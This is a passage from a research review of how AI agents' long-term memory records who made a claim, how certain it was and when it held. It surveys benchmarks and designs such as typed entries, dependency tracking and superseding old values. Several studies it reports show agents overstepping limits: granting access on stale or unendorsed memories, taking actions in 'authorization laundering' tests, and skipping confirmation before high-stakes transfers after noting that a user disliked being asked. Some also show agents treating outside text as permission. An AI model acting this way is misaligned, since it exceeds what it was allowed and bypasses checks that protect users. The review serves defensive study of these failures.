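| Llama 3.1 70B | 77% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77% | 77% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 77% | 77% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

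The tag greatly reduced wrong grants by Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, but both also escalated many requests they should have granted. It had little or no effect on wrong grants by the other three models. With the instruction, every model escalated every request, whether the memory was right or wrong. This complied with the instruction, because the memory was the only evidence of Alice's role.

Kwon attributes the tag's weak effect to models overlooking a note placed beside a confident statement but responding to doubt that is part of the statement itself. This fits the results for "probably" in the access task, but it fits the budget task less well. In the budget task, GPT-4o mini wrongly approved 66% of expenses when the figure came with a note that it "was never reconciled", the same as with no note. In the separate comparison of wordings, a very similar phrase cut its wrong approvals to zero.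 Small differences in the text or the set-up evidently matter, but Kwon's tests don't identify which ones.

The third remedy was to let the agent see a staff directory. Kwon tried this with three models, on six sets of five requests. The models wrongly granted no requests when the directory contradicted the memory, granted legitimate requests when the two agreed, and escalated nothing. This also worked when the memory was stated as fact without a warning, so the improvement came from the directory.

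This was an easy version of the problem, though, because the directory was always right and the prompt described it as authoritative. In medication reconciliation, by contrast, a pharmacist often has two incomplete lists and has to work out which is wrong.

### Choosing what to check

A second source helps only if the agent looks at it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave agents six short memories and let them look up the original records behind any two before making a business decision. According to one memory, a discount had driven customers away and the company should not use it again. A later record had withdrawn this conclusion, and an agent that looked up the memory would see both the original record and the later one.

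The main run used six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They followed the outdated memory in 116 of 150 decisions (77%), mostly because they had used their two checks on other memories. When Nakayashiki made the agents use one of the two checks on the right record, 145 of 150 decisions agreed with the current record, compared with 34 when the agents chose what to check. This is good evidence, from newer models than Kwon's, that agents will accept a correction once they see it.

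Getting agents to check their memories was harder. Adding the date of the latest source record to each memory did not clearly change what they checked. A one-sentence rule telling them to prioritize memories that state a limit on an option they are considering did change it, and raised the share of decisions that matched the current record by 89 percentage points. But the outdated memory in that test stated such a limit, so the rule might not help when the outdated memory is about a promotion.

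A memory can also make agents less likely to check. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents during minor coding chores to stop asking for confirmation so often. The agents wrote notes about this and later faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, such as sending $1.2 million to an unverified account. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 skipped a necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. Without any memory, each model skipped the check in under 1% of cases.

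The source in these notes was right, but the circumstances were often missing. One recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions", though in the original conversation the user was plainly talking about a small chore. Liang and colleagues found that when the models received that full conversation, they still skipped checks in 10% to 60% of cases. Keeping the original words reduced the problem in most tests but didn't remove it.

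### A remark in the text and a label with a rule

The authority labels in AuthMem-Bench worked much better than Kwon's tag. Zhan and colleagues also tested a general warning that memory might be distorted or unreliable. The figures are averages for seven models. An action counted as forbidden if it relied on a claim the user had never approved, and as correct if it relied on the same claim when the user had made it.

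| What the agent received | Forbidden actions | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|
| The bare claim | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with a general warning | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The bare claim with a label and rule | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source in words, a label and rule | 2.7% | 53.9% |

The general warning halved both the forbidden actions and the correct ones. Like Kwon's instruction to distrust the memory, it was the same for every claim, so it could not help the agent tell them apart.

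A source described in words does differ from claim to claim, but an agent that reads "a third-party report says" still has to judge whether such reports are reliable enough for the action in question. The label "Unendorsed" did not require that judgment, because the prompt barred the agent from using a claim with that label to fill in a protected detail, such as a home city, until the user confirmed it.

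The instruction to escalate may have mattered more than the passive tag. In Kwon's tests, Qwen followed the instruction every time but ignored the tag completely.

A model can also break the rule. GPT-5.4 mini still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when the bare claim had a label, while the other six models did so in less than 2%. To avoid this, software can apply the rule before the model sees the memory. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) describes a design in which a sentence from an outside document can count only as a description. If a web page states that the agent may approve refunds, the system can keep the sentence as information but will not treat it as permission.

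The rule should also depend on what the agent is about to do. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) argues that nobody can tell from a memory alone whether it needs checking. An outdated entry about Alice's role does little harm if she wants to read a shared calendar, but a lot if she wants to delete a customer database.

In *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026) had models keep track of changing permissions for purchases, security work and financial trades. When the memory wrongly showed an action as permitted, the agents took it in 99.0% of trials. After the researchers corrected the memory, the agents took the action in one of 390 trials. Strict rules about sources can block legitimate work, however.

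They then tried a filter that kept a stored permission only if every source it cited was entitled to grant it. Unauthorised actions fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but legitimate ones fell from 93.1% to 53.2%, because the filter deleted many valid permissions that also cited a colleague. Some of the remaining errors came from permissions that cited the right person but misstated the limits or missed a later withdrawal. The entry about Alice could pass such a filter too, if the person who promoted her was the one who mentioned the promotion.

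## How should a memory entry record its source and certainty?

A memory entry should record who made a claim, how sure they sounded, when it held and whether anybody has checked it. It should also link to the original conversation. Labelled fields preserve this information better than a remark in brackets, but models still lose much of it when they have to shorten the entry. For the remark about Alice's promotion, a full entry could look like this (with invented details):

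Suppose a user writes, "Alice got promoted to admin, by the way," in message 4 of conversation 212. The memory entry should record Alice's promotion as a reported claim that has never been checked. It should note that the user mentioned it in passing and stated it plainly, but did not say how they knew. It should also give the claim an "as of" date of August 3, 2026, mark the date of the promotion as unknown, and include the original message and its location.

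Nobody has tested this exact format. Experimental evidence supports labelling the source and certainty and linking to the original text, but the case for the other fields rests mainly on argument.

### Labelled fields and brackets

*Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) proposes four fields for each memory entry: the claim, its source, its certainty ("asserted", "hedged", "rumor" or "unverified") and the date when it held. In some languages, speakers must mark whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. English leaves this to optional words such as "reportedly", which a model can drop and still have a complete sentence. An omission is easier to notice when source and certainty are required fields.

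In a small pilot, Kwon had first asked a model to restore the qualifications it had left out. The model changed eight of ten notes, but this made no difference to the final memories because the next round of compression removed the restored qualifications.

For the main experiment, Kwon wrote 60 claims in two versions. One gave the source and certainty in labelled fields, and the other gave the same information in brackets after the claim. The comparison left out the date field. A model then compressed each claim in a batch of eight notes, with a limit of either 25 or 12 words for the whole batch. The same model, shown only the result, judged whether the claim was still there and still qualified.

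| What happened to the claim | Haiku 4.5, labels | Haiku 4.5, brackets | Sonnet 4.5, labels | Sonnet 4.5, brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with its qualification | 30.3% | 14.4% | 56.1% | 40.8% |
| Kept as plain fact | 14.4% | 22.2% | about 9% | about 24% |
| Dropped | 55.3% | 63.3% | about 35% | about 35% |

With Haiku, labels did better than brackets for 37 claims and worse for two. With Sonnet, they did better for 30 and worse for eight. Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before testing the claims on Haiku. Haiku kept the qualification 28.6% of the time with labels and 13.1% with brackets. This is good evidence that labels help these two models when space is very limited. An earlier run with only ten claims, all about office work, found almost no difference between the two formats.

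Even with labels, Haiku lost the qualification or the whole claim about 70% of the time, and Sonnet 44% of the time. The tests allowed only about three words or fewer per note, so a product with more room should lose less. But relying on labels inside text that a model will rewrite would be unwise. It seems safer for software to store the source and certainty in separate database fields and let the model shorten only the claim. In the most successful test of AuthMem-Bench, software stored the authority label alongside the memory in this way.

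It is unclear why labels help. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the bracketed version didn't help either model, so length isn't the reason. Stating the source and certainty in full sentences may work as well as labels, since Kwon could not detect a difference.

Another advantage of fields is that a program can check them. Under Kwon's three rules, the certainty field can't be "asserted" if the original text hedges, the source field can't be empty if the text names a speaker, and the date field can't be empty if the text gives a date. But the program still has to recognise hedges in the original, which the software in *FACTWASH* often failed to do.

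Labels did worst when sources disagreed. In one example, the sales team says the Helsinki office is responsible for a client, but the account plan says Berlin. A single source field has to hold both statements, which puts them back in the kind of clause that models tend to drop. Kwon suggests allowing more than one attribution but has not tested it. The agent could also write one entry per source. If it looks Alice up in the staff directory and finds "viewer", it can save that as a separate finding and link the two entries.

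Another problem is that the certainty field mixes two kinds of information. "Asserted" describes how the speaker put the claim, while "unverified" describes what anyone has done to check it. The remark about Alice was both, so the entry above has a field for each, much as FHIR records an allergy's source separately from its verification status. The distinction could affect what an agent does. In the access tests in *Manufactured Confidence*, naming a user as the source had far less effect than stating that nobody had verified the claim.

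### Types that limit what an entry can become

An accurate entry can become inaccurate when a model later summarises it. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a document that falsely states that the user prefers to make data public. Consolidation turns this statement into a user preference, and in a later session the agent tells the user, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

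To prevent this, He and Yu give every entry a type, which they call its role. They define nine roles, of which these four matter most here:

| Role | What it covers | An example about Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Observed event | Something that a sensor or the agent's software captured directly | The directory returned "viewer" |
| Attributed report | A message from an identified user or third party | A user said that Alice was promoted |
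| Interpretation | A conclusion drawn from other entries | Alice is probably allowed to release software |
| Hypothesis | A guess, for instance from the model's general knowledge | Alice may be leading the team |

The first three correspond roughly to a finding, a reported claim and an assessment.

A model can't change an entry's role by editing it. It has to create a new entry that lists everything it depends on, and the old one stays as it was. A report can lead to an interpretation in this way, and a guess from the model's training can lead to a hypothesis. But no unverified entry can lead to an observation or a report. Let *D* be the set of entries on which a new entry *v* depends:

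If any entry in *D* is unverified, *v* cannot be an observed event or an attributed report.

Hypotheses and unauthenticated text that the agent retrieved count as unverified here. The sentence about making data public can never become a record of something the user said, no matter how many times a model summarises it.

An entry based only on a user's message is a report, not an observation, even if the message describes what the directory shows. If the agent checks the directory itself, it records a new observation with its own date and origin and leaves the earlier report unchanged. When two current entries conflict, the design keeps both and flags the conflict, which avoids the problem with the Helsinki and Berlin offices.

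Recording a claim's source and certainty doesn't show that the claim is true. As He and Yu point out, a digital signature can prove who sent a message, but not that the sender was right.

### When two entries count as two sources

He and Yu also use the links between entries to decide whether one corroborates another. They trace each entry back to its root sources, meaning the original messages, documents or sensor logs. If *R*(*u*) and *R*(*v*) are the sets of accepted root sources for two entries, the entries are independent only if

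*R*(*u*) ≠ ∅, *R*(*v*) ≠ ∅ and *R*(*u*) ∩ *R*(*v*) = ∅

To count as separate confirmations, two entries must each have at least one known root and have no roots in common. Two summaries of the same remark about Alice fail this test, so software that applied it would not count them as separate confirmations.

The test can be wrong in both directions. Suppose two colleagues each tell the agent that Alice is an admin, but both heard it from Alice. Their messages pass the test because they have different roots in the memory store, which has no record of the colleagues' conversations with Alice.

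The opposite error, overlooking independent evidence, can occur when an entry draws on both the user's remark and a directory lookup. The entry is partly based on the remark, so it can't corroborate the remark, even though the lookup is independent evidence. Comparing the remark directly with the lookup would avoid this error.

To test their rules, He and Yu wrote 24 cases by hand. In 19, the agent should not state the claim without qualification, and in the other five it could. Their program got all 24 right. A simpler rule without types let through all 19 unsafe statements, and one that relied on source tags let through 18.

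These results show only that the program follows its authors' rules in cases they chose. No language model wrote the memories or the answers, so the results don't measure how a working agent would perform. A real product must also assign the roles. Software can often do this from a message's origin, but a person or a model still has to judge whether a sentence reports what the user said or interprets it, and a model could get that wrong.

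### Strict checks can discard good memories

A product that rejects every memory not fully supported by its citations will lose many correct memories. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, examined 400 memories that AI systems had written from two collections of test conversations. The passages the systems had cited were not enough to support 47% of them. Liu and Zhao then added up to 12 other passages from before the memory was written, and about 60% of these memories turned out to be supported.

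A single memory may need evidence from several conversations. One of the paper's examples is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", which needs evidence of the move, the job and the causal link between them. The user may have mentioned the move in one session and the reason in another, while the citation covers only the first session.

About a fifth of the 400 memories remained unsupported even with the extra passages. In one case, a woman hoped to found a sports academy, but the memory described her as actively building it.

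Liu and Zhao then had three models decide which of 391 memories to store. The table shows how often the models accepted valid memories with incomplete citations, which a good check should accept, and unsupported memories, which it should reject.

| Model | Valid, citations only | Valid, wider history | Unsupported, citations only | Unsupported, wider history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 82.1% | 93.8% | 84.6% | 80.8% |
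| Gemma-4-31B | 58.0% | 95.5% | 66.7% | 76.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 83.3% | 89.7% |

With the wider history, all three models accepted many good memories they would otherwise have rejected, but two of them also accepted more bad ones. An unsupported memory can look reasonable when it combines several plausible facts from the history. Telling the models to check each part of a memory separately did not reliably help, and they still accepted 59% to 89% of the unsupported memories.

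More detailed checking can also make a model reject correct memories. When Liu and Zhao kept the memories and evidence the same but asked for checks on four additional details, all of them true, Gemma's acceptance of valid memories fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's barely changed.

Losing a valid memory can be as harmful as storing a distorted one. On questions that depended on a particular memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99 percentage points, while distorting it raised the rate by 84 to 93 points. However, an agent missing the memory can at least ask the user, which an agent with a wrong memory has no obvious reason to do.

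These checks are unreliable, so it seems better to label a doubtful memory than to delete it. An entry marked "no support found in the cited messages" could still prompt a question later, and a rule could stop the agent from acting on it in the meantime.

### Keeping the original conversation

An entry's link to its source is useful only if the source still exists. *Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) reports that Memobase deletes messages after processing them and that mem0 loses the origin of a fact when it overwrites that fact. It also reports that Zep, which builds the graph system Graphiti, keeps links to the original episodes. Zhu and Wu work for a company with a competing product, so the developers of these systems might describe them differently.

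Their product records an origin, a date and a pointer to the evidence for each item, and its answers may cite only records that the model has opened. This stops the model from citing records it never opened. They write that it excludes fabrication, but a model can open the right record and still misread it.

*From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a design that keeps the whole conversation as well as summaries of it. TierMem divides the conversation into pages of roughly 750 words, which nobody can alter afterwards, and links each summary to the pages it was drawn from. When a question comes in, a small model called a router checks whether the relevant summaries are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system opens the linked pages and searches further if necessary.

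The design addresses the problem that software has to shorten a conversation before anyone knows what the next question will be. In the paper's example, a summary reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences", which may be adequate until somebody asks whether a snack is safe.

On a standard set of questions about long conversations, the system answered 75.5% correctly from summaries alone and 87.3% when it always used the original text. With the router, it answered 85.1% correctly and took 6.8 seconds per question instead of 17.2. Zhu and colleagues report that the router cut the text the system had to read by 54%, although the saving is about 46% if the router's own reading is counted. On questions that the router sent to the original text, links raised accuracy to 81.7%, from 77.5% when the system had to search for the right pages.

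The router is the weak point for reported claims because it uses the summaries to decide whether to open the original conversation. It missed 28% of the questions for which the summary was inadequate and the original would have helped. "Alice is an admin" looks like a complete answer to a question about Alice's role, so a router may not open the conversation. Zhu and colleagues trained their router to look further when a summary lacks details such as attribution, but they measured correct answers and did not test unattributed claims separately. An entry that says "Checked: never" would at least give the router a sign that the claim is unverified.

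Keeping the original also lets a model write each new summary from it instead of from the last summary. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rewriting and counted how many had changed the status of an event, for instance from planned to completed. The share rose from 15.8% in the first version to 78.1% by the fourth round with Gemma, and from 12.0% to 92.6% with Qwen. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole increase.

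### What Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini show about sources

The companies that make these assistants explain how users can see where remembered information came from. Their main help pages on memory don't mention a certainty label or a record of whether anyone has checked an entry, though the products may store more than the companies document.

Claude saves memories as separate topics during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. When Claude refers to an earlier conversation, its reply includes a link to that conversation as a citation. Anthropic's announcement of the current version, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, describes the topics as short files that users can read, edit or delete. But deleting a conversation does not remove the memories that came from it, so an entry can outlast the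 only record of what the user said. In the older version, which some business customers still have, Claude's summary drops information from deleted conversations.

ChatGPT now gives more information about sources than it once did. OpenAI's original announcement, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, stated that memories "aren't linked to specific conversations". The current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, describes a Sources list that may appear under a reply and can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails. OpenAI warns that the list "may not show every factor that shaped a response". As with Claude, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from.

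Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Your saved info" label on Gemini's replies, and Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps* describes one for previous chats. Google warns that either label can appear by mistake. Users can also ask Gemini whether it used past chats (9to5Google, 2026), but the model's answer may be less reliable than a log kept by the software.

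Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini can retrieve the user's original data from services such as Gmail and Photos when needed. This avoids some of the problems of rewritten entries, since the model can read the email itself. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* adds that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" what it used, so that the user can verify it.

These features mostly show what went into a reply, not what supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to trace what agents do, that a false memory can cause an action without supporting it. A source list could correctly link a reply about Alice to the saved memory "Alice is an admin" without showing that the memory began as a passing remark.

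Recording the source and certainty of an entry matters more for a claim about a colleague or a medical diagnosis, where the user may be repeating what somebody else said, than for a preference such as vegetarian recipes, which the user can easily correct.

Moving memories between assistants makes the source harder to trace. Google's *Make the switch* tells users to ask their old assistant for a summary of their preferences and paste it into Gemini, which saves the details. Anthropic says Claude can similarly extract key information from imported text and store it as individual entries. By then, two companies' models may have rewritten a claim several times. The user also sends the summary, so software that labels memories by sender could record the old assistant's guess as the user's own statement. Marking these entries as imported, with the name of the old assistant, would prevent that.

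## When should a stored claim be checked again, corrected or retired?

An agent should check a stored claim again when something it depends on has changed, or when the harm from acting on a wrong claim would, on average, outweigh the time and effort of checking. If the claim is outdated, the memory store should mark the old entry as superseded and keep it for later audits, but normally show the agent only the current one. Age alone is a poor reason to discard an entry, because some old claims are still true and important.

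### How a correct entry becomes wrong

Sometimes a fact changes and the agent isn't told, as when somebody revoked Alice's admin role in another session. In other cases the agent receives the relevant information but doesn't connect it with the old entry. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and months later mentions a broken leg. The user never says that the cycling has stopped, but an agent planning next week's commute should realise that it has.

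Chao and colleagues built 400 cases of this sort into long chat histories. The best model they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions acceptably. It scored 92% when the new information was about the same thing as the old, such as the user's home city, and the model was asked directly whether the old information still held. It scored only 30% when the question was worded as if the old information still held, and 14% when the change was also indirect, as with the broken leg. Newer models may do better, but people often phrase requests as if nothing had changed.

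An entry can also become wrong because the reason for it stops being true. Suppose an agent has stored the assessment "Alice may release software" because she is an admin. When she loses that role, the assessment is no longer valid, even if the update about her role doesn't mention releases.

### Recording what an entry depends on

*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory design called Tether that stores these reasons. In the paper's example, an assistant checks a software library, a model the library uses and the digital key used to sign the model. All three pass. Twenty-two sessions later, the user mentions a notice that the key has been revoked. Six sessions after that, the user asks the assistant to publish the library. The store still records that the library passed, which was true at the time, and the notice named only the key.

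If an item *v* directly depends on items *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, the rule is:

*v* passes only if *v* itself is sound and *u*₁, *u*₂, … all pass.

The same rule applies to each *u*, so a failure anywhere in the chain reaches *v*. In Tether, a model that records that an item passed also lists the exact versions the result depends on. Before the agent reads the result again, software follows these links through the whole store. If it finds a failure or a newer version, it shows the result as unsettled rather than failed, because only a new check can establish that the result failed. The agent can then check again.

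Truth maintenance systems, which date from the 1970s, already withdrew a program's conclusions when the premises behind them no longer held. With Tether, a language model has to find the premises in conversation.

The main test used 60 simulated histories from software, research and manufacturing. GPT-6 Luna had to decide whether to publish each of 2,903 items and could check any of them. The table shows how often it published an unfit item when the fault lay in something the item depended on.

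| Memory | Unfit items published | Checks per item |
|---|---|---|
| None, so the agent checks everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |
| Similar entries without dependencies | 61.9% | 0.27 |
| The same, but any failure withdraws all earlier results | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| A-Mem, which links related notes | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |

Tether was almost as safe as checking everything and needed 37% fewer checks. With Tether, the agent published 15 unfit items, including items that were themselves faulty. In all 15 cases, the user had mentioned the failure only in passing while asking for something else, and the model writing the memory had not recorded it properly. The remark about Alice's promotion was also made in passing.

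The method works only if the model has recorded what each claim depends on. In the main test, users stated these dependencies in the same message that asked for the check, and the model captured over 99% of them. In a smaller test, some users stated the dependencies in a separate session. The agent published 9.4% of unfit items when that session came before the check and 22.1% when it came after. It published only 1 of 370 unfit items when the recorded chain of dependencies was complete, but 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

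A weaker model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, missed more dependencies and failures, and published 30.1% of these items even in the main setting. Wang and colleagues advise that an agent that must not make a single mistake should check everything if its dependencies may be incomplete. They did not test dependencies that a model would have to infer, though few people would spell out that Alice is allowed to release software because she is an admin.

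### Old entries that are still needed

Some memory designs discard entries to save space, which may do little harm until the history grows long. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, tested this with fictional people. A program first generated facts about them and recorded when each was true, then a language model wrote chats and emails containing those facts. The researcher therefore knows the correct answer for any date. Many other tests extract the answers from finished conversations, and an audit that Spencer cites found errors in 6.4% of the answers in one widely used test.

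Spencer compared five designs:

- a summary that a model keeps within a fixed length
- a store that software searches by similarity of meaning
- a graph that records the source of each claim
- a summary that software assembles automatically from the graph
- a layered design, in which a model writes a summary from the graph and from dated records of events, and the agent also searches the graph for each question

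The automatic summary did worse than the graph and the model-written summary in a first test on short histories, and Spencer did not include it in the nine-week test. The table shows the share of correct answers for the other four and for a model that read the whole history.

| Design | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length summary | 81.2% | 79.6% | 78.4% |
| Similarity search | 75.3% | 68.8% | 74.7% |
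| Graph | 75.9% | 79.0% | 90.4% |
| Layered | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.2% |
| Whole history | 82.4% | 85.8% | 88.9% |

The fixed-length summary did better than the graph at three weeks but clearly worse at nine, because it had dropped older material. Its accuracy on questions about early events fell from 96.3% to 72.2%. The test covered only six fictional users, but the reversal appeared for all six when a second model graded the answers. The second model also scored the whole history slightly higher than the layered design at nine weeks, so it is less certain which design is best.

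A memory system can also lose an entry by misjudging how long a claim will stay true. In one case, a model filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, and an entry about a passing cold then replaced it. Models put only 120 of 161 facts into the expected category on a scale from permanent to short-lived.

Waiting for the agent to express doubt is not a safe way to decide when to check a stored claim, because the agent may give no sign that its memory is missing something. The layered design had the fewest wrong answers (132 of 972), but the agent said that it didn't know in only eight of these. In the other 124 (93.9%), it gave a specific wrong answer, compared with 62.7% of the wrong answers from similarity search. The layered design still gave fewer specific wrong answers in total, although this advantage almost disappeared under the second grader.

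### Overwriting, deleting and superseding

Once a check shows that Alice is now a viewer, software can correct the old entry in three ways.

| Method | What the agent reads next | What an auditor can find later |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the entry | Alice is a viewer | Only the current role |
| Delete the entry | Nothing about her role | No trace of the old role or the correction |
| Supersede the entry | Alice is a viewer, perhaps with her earlier role | Both roles, their dates and the source of the change |

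Suppose the agent approved a release by Alice before the correction, and an auditor later asks why. If the store has overwritten the entry, the approval looks like an inexplicable mistake. If it has deleted the entry, the auditor can't tell whether the agent ever had any evidence. A separate log of changes could supply the missing history in either case. Even after a deletion, a model may extract the same claim again if the original conversation remains.

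Overwriting is common in practice. *StaleBench* (2026) found that LangMem replaced outdated values in place, making 375 updates while processing 329 statements. LangMem also stored memories that no statement supported, such as "the user is likely interested in cycling". An auditor would need the original statements to discover that these memories were unsupported.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, tested ways of updating memory on 100 small cases in which new information replaced an old fact, asking about both the present and the past. A model that rewrote entries in place answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past. Their own design, which keeps the original text and changes only its status, answered every question of both kinds correctly.

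The design gives each entry one of four statuses: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. If a user moves, the old home city becomes superseded, a claim that relied on it needs verification, and a past decision based on that claim becomes historical only. The researchers supplied the links between entries, but a real product would have to find them itself.

Old values can also become current again, for instance if Alice gets her role back. *EvalMem* (2026) tested seven memory systems and found that such reversals were the hardest kind of change, with 47.3% of answers correct.

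The main argument against keeping old entries is that they can mislead the agent. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two small models four statements and a question, with instructions that later statements replace earlier ones. When one statement gave the current answer and the other three were irrelevant, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one of the irrelevant statements with an outdated answer, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. The effect may be smaller in ordinary use. Many of the "outdated" answers were true in the real world and the updates were invented, so the models may have relied on what they had learned in training.

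How software presents the old value may also matter. On questions about earlier values, Spencer's agents gave 79 of 81 correct answers when the current entry mentioned the earlier value in prose, and 72 of 81 when the store kept each version as a separate dated entry. For Alice, the first format might read "Alice is a viewer; she was an admin until August 20". Spencer attributes the difference to the separate entries, which show the model the outdated value again. The difference is seven answers, and the designs differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

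These results are compatible if the store keeps more than it shows the agent. It can give the agent one current sentence and preserve every version for an auditor, much as a clinical addendum leaves the original legible. Deletion is still appropriate when a user wants information removed for privacy.

### When a check is worth its cost

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* treats the decision to check as a calculation. The simplified version below, for Alice, uses only illustrative numbers.

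Let *p* be the probability that the entry is wrong now, *L* the loss if the agent grants a request she isn't entitled to make, and *D* the cost of refusing a legitimate one. A check costs *c* and gives the right answer with probability *r*. The expected costs are:

- Grant without checking: *A* = *pL*
- Refuse without checking: *R* = (1 − *p*)*D*
- Check and follow the result: *c* + (1 − *r*)(*A* + *R*)

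The agent should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Suppose Alice's promotion to admin was real, and an admin has a 2% chance of losing the role each week. After five weeks, the probability that she has lost it is *p* = 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. Asking her manager costs $5 and gives the right answer 95% of the time, and wrongly refusing a request costs $50.

| Request | Loss if wrongly granted | Grant | Check first | Refuse | Cheapest |
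|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See a shared calendar | $10 | $1 | $7.30 | $45 | Grant |
| Release software | $1,000 | $100 | $12.25 | $45 | Check first |
| Delete a customer database | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $5,007.25 | $45 | Refuse |

Even if the manager said she was still an admin, there would be a 0.6% chance that she wasn't, and the expected loss from the deletion would be about $5,800. The agent should refuse the deletion unless it can get a much more reliable check.

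With these numbers, checking becomes cheaper than granting after about three days for a release and about 49 weeks for the calendar. A single expiry date for the entry would suit at most one of them. If the agent can use a very reliable staff directory for a fraction of a cent, it should look her up even for the calendar.

*p* is the hardest number to estimate. It starts above zero for a claim that nobody has verified, because the claim may have been wrong from the beginning. It should also rise sharply when something the claim depends on turns out to be wrong, even if the entry is recent.

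In one set of simulated tasks, the full method, which can choose among several checks, spent 33.9% less on checks than a simpler policy with the same information. Neither policy approved a harmful action or blocked a safe one. In a second environment, the full method spent 21.3% less, but it approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases and carried out only 70.5% of the safe ones.

Agents left to choose their own checks may miss the important one. In a further run of Nakayashiki's experiment, with six memories, agents looked up the outdated one in 17% of cases when allowed two checks and 89% when allowed four. A calculation could direct limited checks better, but somebody has to estimate the losses it uses. If they set *L* too low for deleting a database, the agent will skip the check before deleting one.

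## Which documentation practices carry over to AI memory, and which do not?

Checking a second source before acting carries over best. Recording who made a claim also works if software ties the source to a rule about what the agent may do. Correcting an entry without erasing the old version works too. It is doubtful that marking copied text for the reader carries over. The other practices could plausibly carry over but are largely untested in AI agents.

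In the table, "supported" means that at least one controlled comparison with AI agents found a clear benefit and the clinical evidence doesn't contradict it. "Plausible" means the evidence is indirect or mixed. "Doubtful" means the evidence points against the practice, or there is little reason to expect it to help.

| Practice | Clinical evidence | AI evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate places for claims, findings and assessments | Doctors have used them for decades, but entries often sit under the wrong heading | Typed entries blocked unsafe statements in 24 hand-written cases | Plausible |
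| A named source | No experiment has varied the attribution alone | Naming the source in words changed little; a source label with a rule worked well | Supported with a rule, doubtful without one |
| Certainty labels | Standard fields exist, but nobody knows their effect on care | "Probably" and "unverified" made some models more careful and had little effect on others | Plausible |
| Visible copying | Expert advice only | Links between entries helped when software followed them | Doubtful as a mark for the reader |
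| A second source before consequential action | Allergy tests correct labels, and reconciliation probably corrects medicine lists | Agents that saw a reliable second source nearly always decided correctly | Supported |
| Fresh history-taking | Interviews led staff to remove many allergy labels, but without a control group | No direct test | Plausible |
| Correction without erasure | A professional convention; deleted allergy labels can return | Keeping old versions preserved answers about the past, but outdated values misled small models | Supported, if the agent normally sees only the current entry |
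| Review by the person described | A fifth of surveyed patients who read their notes reported a mistake | Several assistants let users edit memories, but nobody has measured the effect on accuracy | Plausible |

### The closer calls

Keeping claims, findings and assessments in separate places is well established in medicine, but the headings don't stop a doctor from recording an examination that never happened. For AI memory, the main advantage of this separation is that software can compare one kind of entry with another. For example, *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a store that keeps passages of conversation apart from the claims a model draws from them, and requires every claim to point to a passage.

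*Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (Pugh, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of such a comparison at the health company Verily. The design stores what patients say separately from their medical records, which the agent can read but not change. A model compares each new statement with the record and flags contradictions and missing information. The researchers used a model to help write 243 test conversations, each containing such a discrepancy, and mixed them into 432 real coaching sessions.

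The model flagged 84.4% of the discrepancies when it received accurate memories, but only 70.8% when the system first wrote the memories from the conversations. Ten dangerous discrepancies went unnoticed because the memory had lost the important detail, such as the name of a drug. Pugh and colleagues did not compare their design with a single mixed store, so they can't show how much the separation itself helped.

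A named source gets a better verdict than a certainty label mainly because researchers have tested source labels together with a rule. Software can also usually tell who sent a message, whereas a model has to judge how certain the message sounds. A memory system can lose one kind of information and keep the other. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon gave the memory product Zep claims about 12 invented people. Zep never turned "probably an admin" into a plain fact, but it turned all 12 claims attributed to somebody and 11 of 12 rumours into plain facts.

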